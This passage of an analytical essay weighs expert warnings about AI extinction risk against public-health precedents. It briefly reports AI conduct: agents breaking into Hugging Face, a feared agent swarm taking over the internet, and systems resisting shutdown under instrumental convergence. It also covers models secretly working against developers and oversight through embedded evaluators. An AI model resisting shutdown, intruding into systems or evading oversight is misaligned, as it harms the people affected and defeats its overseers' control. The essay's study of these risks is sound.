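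Despite their disagreement, both teams value surveys for showing what concerns researchers. AI Impacts calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and says they should serve only as rough estimates. It defends collecting them because the surveys disproved a common claim that nobody working in AI was worried. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by the team behind the open-question survey, values experts' answers as evidence of current concerns and makes no claim that they predict the future. On either account, the 10% median shows that many researchers are not reassured. It is, however, poor evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 1% or 30%.

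### Builders, safety specialists and social scientists

In 2020 governments had a fairly clear idea of who could predict how a virus would spread. Nobody expected heart surgeons to model the epidemic, since they might not know even what a serial interval is (the time between one patient's first symptoms and those of the person they infect). People disagree much more about who counts as an expert on AI safety.

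Field's survey suggests that people can know how to build AI without having studied its dangers. A basic idea in AI safety is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which does not match its results.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas.

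Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. Ignorance may make people complacent, but people who already find the danger implausible also have little reason to read about it. Some may also know an idea without knowing the term for it, such as a programmer who has thought about a system resisting shutdown. Instrumental convergence is a prediction, whereas epidemiologists have measured serial intervals in patients.

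The safety specialists, for their part, knew slightly less than other respondents about standard machine learning methods. The survey included only about ten of these specialists, mostly from one fellowship programme, so this finding could easily change in a larger sample.

A more serious difficulty is that experts choose their field. Few people would spend a career on a danger they consider imaginary, so a survey of AI safety specialists will find high estimates of the risk whether or not it is real. Ahmed and colleagues describe a close-knit field with its own jargon, which suggests that newcomers may absorb its assumptions along with its methods. Selection also affects the people who build AI, since few would spend their careers on a technology they expected to end in disaster.

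People who build AI are, on the whole, much more hopeful about it than the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found in 2024 that 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of American adults. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Both groups may have been right, because someone with skills in AI has better prospects than someone whose work AI might replace.

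This reverses the pattern of April 2020, when British experts expected more deaths from COVID-19 than laypeople did. Deferring to AI experts in general may therefore make a person less worried, whereas deferring to safety specialists would make them more worried. But experts who are optimistic about AI can also see danger in it. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as seeing both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 a median probability of 62%, compared with 35% among the public.

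Pew also found that experts and the public were both more worried that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Social scientists question whether builders or safety specialists should have the final say. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study the social side of science and technology, cite research suggesting that people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than those one step removed. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Including them would have brought in people who study discrimination and other harms AI already causes, and might have changed the results.

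Each group knows most about a different part of the question. A simple way to divide up the risk of AI taking control is

P(takeover) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

where A means that developers build systems capable of it, B means that those systems act against people, and C means that people fail to stop them. Builders know most about A, although 76% of respondents to a survey of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to human-level general intelligence, and experts have underestimated AI progress before. Safety specialists know most about B. C depends partly on how companies and governments behave in an emergency, which social scientists study, and partly on how capable the systems are. If the three probabilities are 80%, 25% and 15%, the risk is 3%. Raising only the last to 50% makes it 10%. Two people can therefore agree on everything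 technical and still differ by a factor of three.

Surveys would be better if each group answered questions about the part it knows. Some researchers already ask narrower questions. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would gradually become able to develop AI themselves, but disagreed about what would follow.

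### Why a thousand experts can count as ten

Even in a perfect sample of the right experts, agreement is weaker evidence if they all learned from the same sources. Goldman's disciples, who believe whatever their teacher believes, are the extreme case. Most experts are only partly dependent on one another, and a standard statistical formula shows how much that weakens the evidence.

Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity. Their errors are of similar size, with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one expert's mistake reveals nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of their average is

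σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent experts it would be σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore as informative as this many independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 experts and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of independent experts is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding more experts hardly raises this number, because it cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 10 here. At the same correlation, the 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey would count as 9.9 independent experts, and the 59 summit attendees as 8.7.

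The relevant correlation is between experts' errors. Astronomers agree about the next eclipse because they are all right, so their agreement doesn't make them less reliable. Measuring the correlation requires comparing experts' estimates with what actually happened, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub could do every week. Nobody can do this for extinction, so the correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. But a correlation of zero is hard to believe, because AI researchers read many of the same papers and respond to the same famous warnings, and many safety experts also share employers and funders.

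Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independent judgement. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent, because the models probably learned from published expert polls, among other sources. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their 241 answers are worth about as much as two independent ones.

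The formula also applies to sceptics, who have their own favourite arguments and famous names. It gives no reason to think the risk is lower than experts say. It implies that a listener learns more from one expert who reached a conclusion from different evidence or arguments than from a hundred more signatures on a letter.

### One voice, or room for dissent

After COVID-19, health agencies were advised to speak with one voice. This makes sense for instructions, because people don't know what to do if one official says to wear a mask and another says not to. An agency such as the CDC can publish a single message. AI safety experts have no agency with that role, and they seldom need millions of people to do the same thing at once.

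AI safety experts have come closest to a shared position in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said in 2023 that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers. The statement is a single sentence that gives no probability and proposes no law. A longer statement from July 2026, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, says the world may need "the option to buy time" if AI progress outruns people's ability to control it. It does not call for a slowdown now.

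Both statements attracted wide support by staying close to the first of the three claims, that the risk deserves more work. A campaigner who cites them as support for a ban makes much the same mistake as British ministers who said they were following the science. In both cases, the experts agreed about a danger but did not settle what to do about it.

Speaking with one voice about estimates of AI risk would do harm, even if a body existed to speak for the experts, because outsiders could no longer see how widely the experts differed. The lesson about speaking with one voice would carry over in an emergency, for instance if malicious AI software were spreading between hospitals and their staff needed to know which systems to disconnect. A government agency would have to give that instruction, and it would need to choose its spokesperson beforehand.

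The opposite advice, to listen to dissenters, carries over well to AI. During the pandemic, some scientists who opposed lockdowns complained that officials had shut them out. In AI, the advice protects people on both sides, because who counts as a dissenter depends on the group. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 60% is an outlier among AI researchers, while one who says 5% was at the bottom of the range at the February summit.

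Dissenters can contribute reasons, but not every view deserves equal weight, and five people repeating one argument provide little more than one opinion. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews in 2026 with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade admits that it approached people it knew and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore can't show how many experts agree, but viewers can still judge the arguments.

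Survey organisers could make dissent easier to see by publishing the full spread of answers next to the median. In a Delphi study, they could also publish the first-round ratings, which participants give before they read anyone else's reasons. People who refuse to take part are harder to include. In 2024, AI Impacts gave them a link where they could explain why, but only 12 responded, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Dietterich's objections to the 2023 survey don't show up in the published percentages, and became public because a journalist asked him.

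## Ties to the companies being warned about

People who cannot check an expert's forecast can still ask what the expert stands to gain from it. An expert has a conflict of interest when their money, job or reputation is at stake in a way that could bias their judgement. In September 2026, employees of AI companies issued unusually stark warnings while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics saw the warnings as advertising.

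### Jobs, shares, access and grants

Nobody has a reliable count of the safety researchers who work for AI developers. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people), while fewer than 200 work specifically on safety. The second figure is so low that it must be based on a narrow definition of safety work, and it doesn't show how many of those people work for the developers.

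Developers often pay staff partly in shares. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) says that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any shares become theirs. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

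Researchers outside the companies depend on them too. They can test a public model, but the developer decides who gets access to a model before its release and on what terms. Their grants may also come from investors in the companies they study. Two of the largest private donors to AI safety, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021.

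### Public health and the vaccine makers

Public health experts also had industry ties. Patrick Vallance ran research at the drug company GSK before he became the British government's chief scientific adviser. In 2020 he still held GSK shares worth about £600,000 while the company was working on a COVID-19 vaccine. The government said he took no part in commercial decisions about vaccines. In the United States, the CDC barred members of its vaccine committee from working for vaccine makers. Members with other ties, such as running a company's clinical trial, had to declare them and abstain from the relevant votes.

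The American rules seem to have reduced conflicts of interest. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of committee members declaring a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. But suspicion remained. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited conflicts of interest when he removed the whole committee in June 2025, and the distrustful Americans whom Perlis and colleagues surveyed complained most often that medicine puts money before patients.

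Vaccine makers also had to show their trial data to a regulator before they could sell a vaccine, so nobody had to rely on an adviser's word alone. American law has no equivalent requirement for AI models.

The accusation against AI experts is also stranger, because critics say they promote a product by calling it dangerous, whereas health experts were accused of promoting one by calling it safe. If a vaccine maker's own scientist announced that its vaccine might kill people, hardly anyone would suspect her of trying to raise the share price, but many people suspect that motive when the warning is about AI. The strength of the accusation therefore depends largely on whether a warning helps or hurts the company.

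### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned in early September after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that he thought their safety work was too weak for the commercial pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports his suggestion that preventing a race might take measures as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

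Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He had worked there for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars, but Mills gives no figure. She adds that Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI. Those shares gave him little motive to publicly accuse OpenAI of recklessness, but they are a financial tie to the industry.

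Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon the next day. Headlines focused on his estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system aligned, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A company trying to reassure its business customers would be unlikely to write that.

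On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive also argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI was improving faster than people could make it safe (Amodei, 2026). He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then an agreement among democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and finally an international agreement.

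Anthropic had by then filed a confidential draft of the paperwork for a public share sale, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company was also describing a potential market worth $30 trillion and had just made a profit two quarters in a row.

### Hype, distraction and capture

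Ian Bremmer, a political scientist writing for GZERO Media, thinks that AI's risks are real but that AI leaders exaggerate them, some strategically and some without realising it. Talk of an all-powerful product builds excitement before a share sale. A slower pace of development would also suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres.

These two motives are hard to reconcile, because investors pay for fast growth and a company trying to excite them has reason not to ask for a slowdown. The second motive is more plausible, because if every developer slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

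Ball's essay in Prospect is more about how the industry captures public debate than how it captures the law. He says the industry has taught the public to see its leaders as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand. In his view, predictions of doom flatter these leaders as much as promises of abundance do, and reporters forget to ask critics for their views. Ball does not think the executives are lying, since they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who worries that rules written for an imagined future will not limit the power the companies already have.

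Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more about AI agents doing so by themselves, so the public has not simply adopted the industry's fears. Amodei's essay also covers cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, so it does not fit the charge that talk of extinction crowds out all nearer-term risks. But its list of risks leaves out copyright, surveillance and the power of the companies themselves, which are among Ball's main concerns.

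Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular of the cynical stories: large developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. An audit that costs little by Anthropic's standards could ruin a start-up. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* made a similar accusation, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

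In November, Amodei (2026) asked legislators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself and broader control of the pace of AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company seeking protection would normally ask for a single national rulebook and immunity for anyone who follows it.

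Those positions count against deliberate capture, but they do not show that the plan would treat competitors equally. A limit on the pace of progress tends to preserve the companies' ranking at the time it starts, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he does not want Amodei to set the pace, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In Bennett's terms, a person can believe Amodei about the danger and still refuse to follow his recommendation.

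### Alexander's three replies

Alexander thinks all these stories are clearly false. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the company leaders held these fears before they had companies, and that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb".

He relies on the AI Impacts survey for the views of outsiders, since its respondents were mostly academics, and on some famous names, such as Geoffrey Hinton. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023 without having worked for a major AI company. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The survey and cases like Bengio's show that concern is common among people with no shares to promote, which refutes the idea that marketing departments invented the fear. The claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" is stronger, because it requires a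 comparison with researchers at the leading companies, and AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few of them.

The history is Alexander's best evidence. A 62-page record from October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, shows him discussing strategy on the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped to make AI developers cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of developers to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company would raise money and win.

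A man who held these views in 2013 did not invent them for a share sale in 2026, but his position could still have influenced his view of when to slow down. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic trailed OpenAI, and he favours pacing now that Anthropic leads. His technical explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. The influence of his position and the technical explanation both predict the same change of mind, so a listener can't tell from the change which is correct.

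Alexander's last reply is that scaring people is a poor way to make money. Some evidence from 2026 supports him. Kokal writes in *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* that OpenAI was delaying its listing by the end of September, although she does not say that the warnings caused the delay. Also in September, 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

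The industry's political spending supports the same conclusion. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen have put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. If strict rules benefited the big developers, the president of one of them would have little reason to spend money fighting such rules. Another, harsher interpretation is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing so that the company could enjoy a reputation for caution while its president paid for the opposite. The reply also does not answer Bremmer's suggestion that some leaders exaggerate without realising it, because that requires no planning.

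### How much an interested witness should count

The dispute over motives affects how much a warning should change a listener's belief in the danger. As with Goldman's experts X and Y, that depends on how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. The listener multiplies the odds that the danger is real by that number.

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. The ratios in this table are invented to show the reasoning.

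| Who gives the warning | How many times likelier the warning is if the danger is real | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose company might profit from alarm | 1.5 | About 7% |
| An expert with nothing to gain or lose | 4 | About 17% |
| Someone who gives up wealth to speak | 10 | About 34% |

An executive who profits from alarm might well warn of danger even if there were none, so his warning is only weak evidence. A listener would still be wrong to ignore it completely. The warning would count as evidence against the danger only if he were less likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

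Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan probably belongs above the first row of the table, since it seems unlikely to attract customers. Amodei's essay is harder to place, because someone who accepts the capture reading would put it near the first row, while someone who thinks pacing would make Anthropic lose its lead would put it much higher. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Published figures could support that claim. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it sometimes acts well even when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't.

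The last row overstates what the public learned from Coxon, because people heard of him only after he resigned. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading developers employ 5,000 people, and that if there is no real danger, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of resigning with a public warning. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is about 63%. If real danger made each person ten times as likely to resign, at least one resignation would be almost certain. News that somebody has resigned is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the danger is real, which raises a probability of 5% to just under 8%. Many resignations in one year would be far stronger evidence, as long as the people leaving were not simply following one another.

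Speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed students an argument attributed to a convicted criminal. He was more persuasive when he called for stronger prosecutors than when he called for weaker ones. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. The speech persuaded them more if they believed he had given it to a pro-business audience. Both experiments measured persuasion, not accuracy, so they also show how someone could gain trust by pretending to act against their own interest.

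AI company leaders start with very little of this credit. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans had no trust in them, 29% had not much and only 3% had a lot. Yet 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so many people must share the leaders' stated fear without trusting the leaders. Their concern may come from the summer's hacking incidents, other experts or films. The poll did not cover safety researchers, whom the public may or may not distinguish from the executives who pay them.

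If the warnings were meant as advertising, they did not win over the public. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as the 55% who said so in March. Investors may have reacted differently.

### Sincere and wrong

People arguing over whether the warnings are honest easily forget that they could be sincere and still wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of the extinction warnings. In AI as Normal Technology, they complain that people in the debate recognise only two kinds of genius, a benevolent one who sees doom coming and an evil one who pretends to. They also doubt that anyone coordinated the reaction to Coxon's resignation. In their account, frustrated safety researchers all seized on his story at once, which made the response look organised to outsiders.

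This possibility limits what a costly resignation can prove. Giving up shares is strong evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote. It is evidence of danger only to the extent that people like him tend to form that belief when it is true and not when it is false. Bremmer's best objection is about whether the belief is true, not about Coxon's motives. When someone pressed Coxon on how AI would end humanity, he suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. Bremmer thinks these could kill people without ending civilisation.

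Experts' judgement can also be biased when no money is at stake. Peter Sandman, who spent about 50 years advising companies, governments and health agencies on how to communicate risk, gave a talk in February 2024 on what shapes an expert's opinion besides expertise. He warned that he was offering anecdotes, not his own research. Like Cowen, he thought that public health experts, who value health above other goods, gave too little weight to schooling, income and liberty. Francis Collins, who had led the US National Institutes of Health, admitted in January 2024 that officials had attached "infinite value" to saving a life and none to the disruption they caused.

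Sandman describes a case that a rule about shareholdings would not have caught. The American Cancer Society commissioned a study to persuade employers that staff who smoked were costing them money. The study found that smokers saved their employers money by dying sooner after they retired. The society suppressed the result and kept using the old argument, and Sandman was told fairly plainly that public health mattered more than the truth.

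An AI safety expert has a similar non-financial stake. If AI turns out to be easy to control, she will have spent her career on a problem that hardly mattered. Working for a developer can bias her judgement in the other direction. Coxon told Mills that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive, and that it helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. An employee can exaggerate the danger of AI in general while underrating the danger of the system she is helping to build.

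Sandman mentions a way to detect such biases. Researchers write two papers with identical methods and opposite conclusions, then ask each expert to judge the methods of one. The experts find more flaws in the paper whose conclusion they dislike. Someone could run the same test on AI safety experts and their critics, using papers about whether models deceive their testers.

### Disclosing ties and keeping a distance

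The usual advice to experts with industry ties is to disclose them and keep a distance from the company. The advice on disclosure applies to AI almost unchanged. An expert who warns about AI can name her employer, her shares and her funders, and can say whether any of the funders has invested in an AI developer. Coxon's account of his shares at both companies, including the part that weakened his case, helped listeners judge him. Disclosure doesn't reduce the biases that come with a role, and the history of the CDC's committee suggests that it will not silence a determined critic. It is still worth doing because it takes so little effort.

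Keeping full distance from the companies would do much more harm in AI safety than in public health. A scientist can stay away from Pfizer and still study its vaccine, because hospitals and health agencies record what happens to the people who receive it. There is no such public record for an AI model in training, so outsiders cannot see what its developers rewarded it for or how it behaved in internal use unless the company shows them. If every safety researcher refused to deal with the developers, the developers would still build the same systems, and the public would know less about them. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher who studies AI, told Kokal that outsiders already find the warnings very hard to judge.

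AI needs people with access but no financial stake, and embedded evaluators are an attempt to supply them. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it says.

On 15 October, Anthropic admitted its first team of outside evaluators, six METR employees, and gave them office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction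 without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's standard bars evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially, and METR keeps its researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects away from the team's work, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports.

The arrangement is weaker for others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it named as an evaluator, for the work, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but an account manager who wants to keep that client has the same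 kind of motive that critics saw in Vallance's GSK shares.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. By December he had concluded that neither company was fully honouring the promise, because both had trade secrets to protect.

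The team's small size is another limit. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's argument about staffing is sound, even though his company sells security services and may benefit from demand for more auditing.

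Banks also cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if she owns no shares and takes no fee. A government could remove that reason by appointing the evaluators and billing the companies. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law on embedded evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but without such a law, nothing obliges it to invite METR back.

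## Warnings followed by nothing

Even an expert with no stake in an AI company can lose the public's trust by warning of a disaster that never comes. Health officials learned this in 1976 and again in 2009, and critics say AI safety experts have been raising false alarms since 2019. But it can be right to warn of an unlikely harm, so the fact that nothing happened doesn't by itself show that the expert made a mistake.

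### When an unlikely harm justifies a warning

The cost-benefit test for restrictions on AI also works for warnings. For a precaution that would prevent the whole loss, it reduces to

p > C/L,

so the probability of the harm has to be greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss. Imagine a town below a weak dam. An evacuation costs $1 million, and a flood that catches people at home would cost $50 million. The loss is 50 times the cost, so the town should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%.

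Suppose engineers warn the town 20 times, and the true risk each time is 5%. On average, one flood comes and 19 evacuations turn out to be unnecessary. The town still comes out ahead, because it spends $20 million to avoid a $50 million loss. But there is a 36% chance that no flood follows any of the 20 warnings, even though the engineers' advice was good every time.

The cost of a warning includes any damage to trust. If each unnecessary evacuation makes residents more reluctant to leave next time, and this adds $2 million to the expected losses from later floods, the full cost is $3 million and the threshold rises to 6%. Warnings at 5% would then do more harm than good.

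People sometimes forgive a false alarm. In 1976, officials evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, but the eruption they feared did not come. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, the evacuation was later considered justified, whereas failures to warn before eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand drew lasting criticism.

### The preparedness paradox

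Sometimes nothing happens because people acted on a warning. The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention can make the warning look like a false alarm. Before 2000, for example, programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year with two digits. Few serious failures followed, and some people decided the "Y2K bug" had been a hoax.

| | People take effective precautions | People ignore the warning |
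|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Nothing happens | Disaster |
| **The danger is not real** | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

An observer sees only one of these four outcomes, and three of them look the same. The better the precautions, the less we learn when nothing happens. Suppose someone thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real and that precautions would stop a real one 90% of the time. If people take the precautions and nothing happens, she should lower her estimate only to about 47%. If people had taken no precautions, and a real danger would certainly have struck by now, the lack of harm would prove that the danger wasn't real.

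Anyone whose prediction fails can also use the paradox as an excuse and claim that the warning worked. To support that claim, they need evidence that people acted on the warning early enough, and in a way that could have prevented the harm. The best evidence is a comparison with people who went without the precaution, such as the placebo group in Pfizer's vaccine trial. No such comparison is possible for human extinction, because it would affect everyone.

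### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, a flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The CDC's vaccine advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible, but gave no probability. The agency's director, David Sencer, recommended offering a vaccine to the entire population, arguing in a memo to the health secretary that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Sencer and Donald Millar, the vaccination campaign's director, describe what happened next in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006).

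President Ford announced the programme beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed polio vaccines. It cost $137 million, though newspapers reported $1.9 billion, the total for the spending bill that included it. Vaccine makers then refused to deliver unless the government protected them from lawsuits, which made people suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. About 45 million Americans received it in ten weeks.

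The pandemic never came, but doctors monitoring side effects found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Later research on a link between flu vaccines and the syndrome gave inconsistent results. Officials halted vaccination on 16 December. Four days later a New York Times article called the campaign a "fiasco", and in February a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

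The preparedness paradox does not apply to this warning, because the virus had still not spread when vaccination began about eight months after the outbreak. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, nobody ever isolated the virus outside Fort Dix.

The decision may still have been reasonable. The 1918 pandemic caused an estimated 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. If vaccination could have prevented half that many deaths in a similar pandemic, the campaign would have been worth 450 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, even if all were fatal, as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.2%. This calculation leaves out the money spent and the trust lost, and most flu pandemics are much milder than the one in 1918.

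A better criticism is that officials did not adjust to the evidence. A CDC adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it, and that option was stronger by October, after months without a case elsewhere. Sencer and Millar reply that if officials had waited for the virus to spread before vaccinating, it could have spread faster than they could vaccinate people, and that in 1918 several months passed between the first outbreak and the widespread ones. They accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. They also admit that a president's personal involvement makes a programme harder to change or stop.

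Sencer and Millar still conclude that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They call the risk of unnecessary cost minimal, but they count only money. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals* reports that the campaign also had lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccines and reduced confidence in the officials responsible.

### The WHO and the 2009 pandemic

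On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of a different swine flu, H1N1. The declaration followed the rules of the time, which depended on how far a virus had spread, not how deadly it was, but many people understood it as a warning of mass death. By May 2010 the virus had caused 18,036 recorded deaths, according to *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention*. That count missed many deaths among people who were never tested, but the pandemic was still much milder than experts had feared.

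Governments had ordered millions of doses of vaccine, but many arrived after the main waves of infection had peaked. Vaccination rates were low, and countries were left with large unused stocks. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, a Swiss study, describes the result as a "crisis of public trust" in the institutions that had managed the outbreak. According to *Vaccine Narratives and Public Health*, the Council of Europe blamed the WHO for proposing vaccination as the response. In France, critics accused health authorities of alarmism and secretive purchasing, and some government advisers of conflicts of interest. Only 8% of the French population received the vaccine, according to *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France*.

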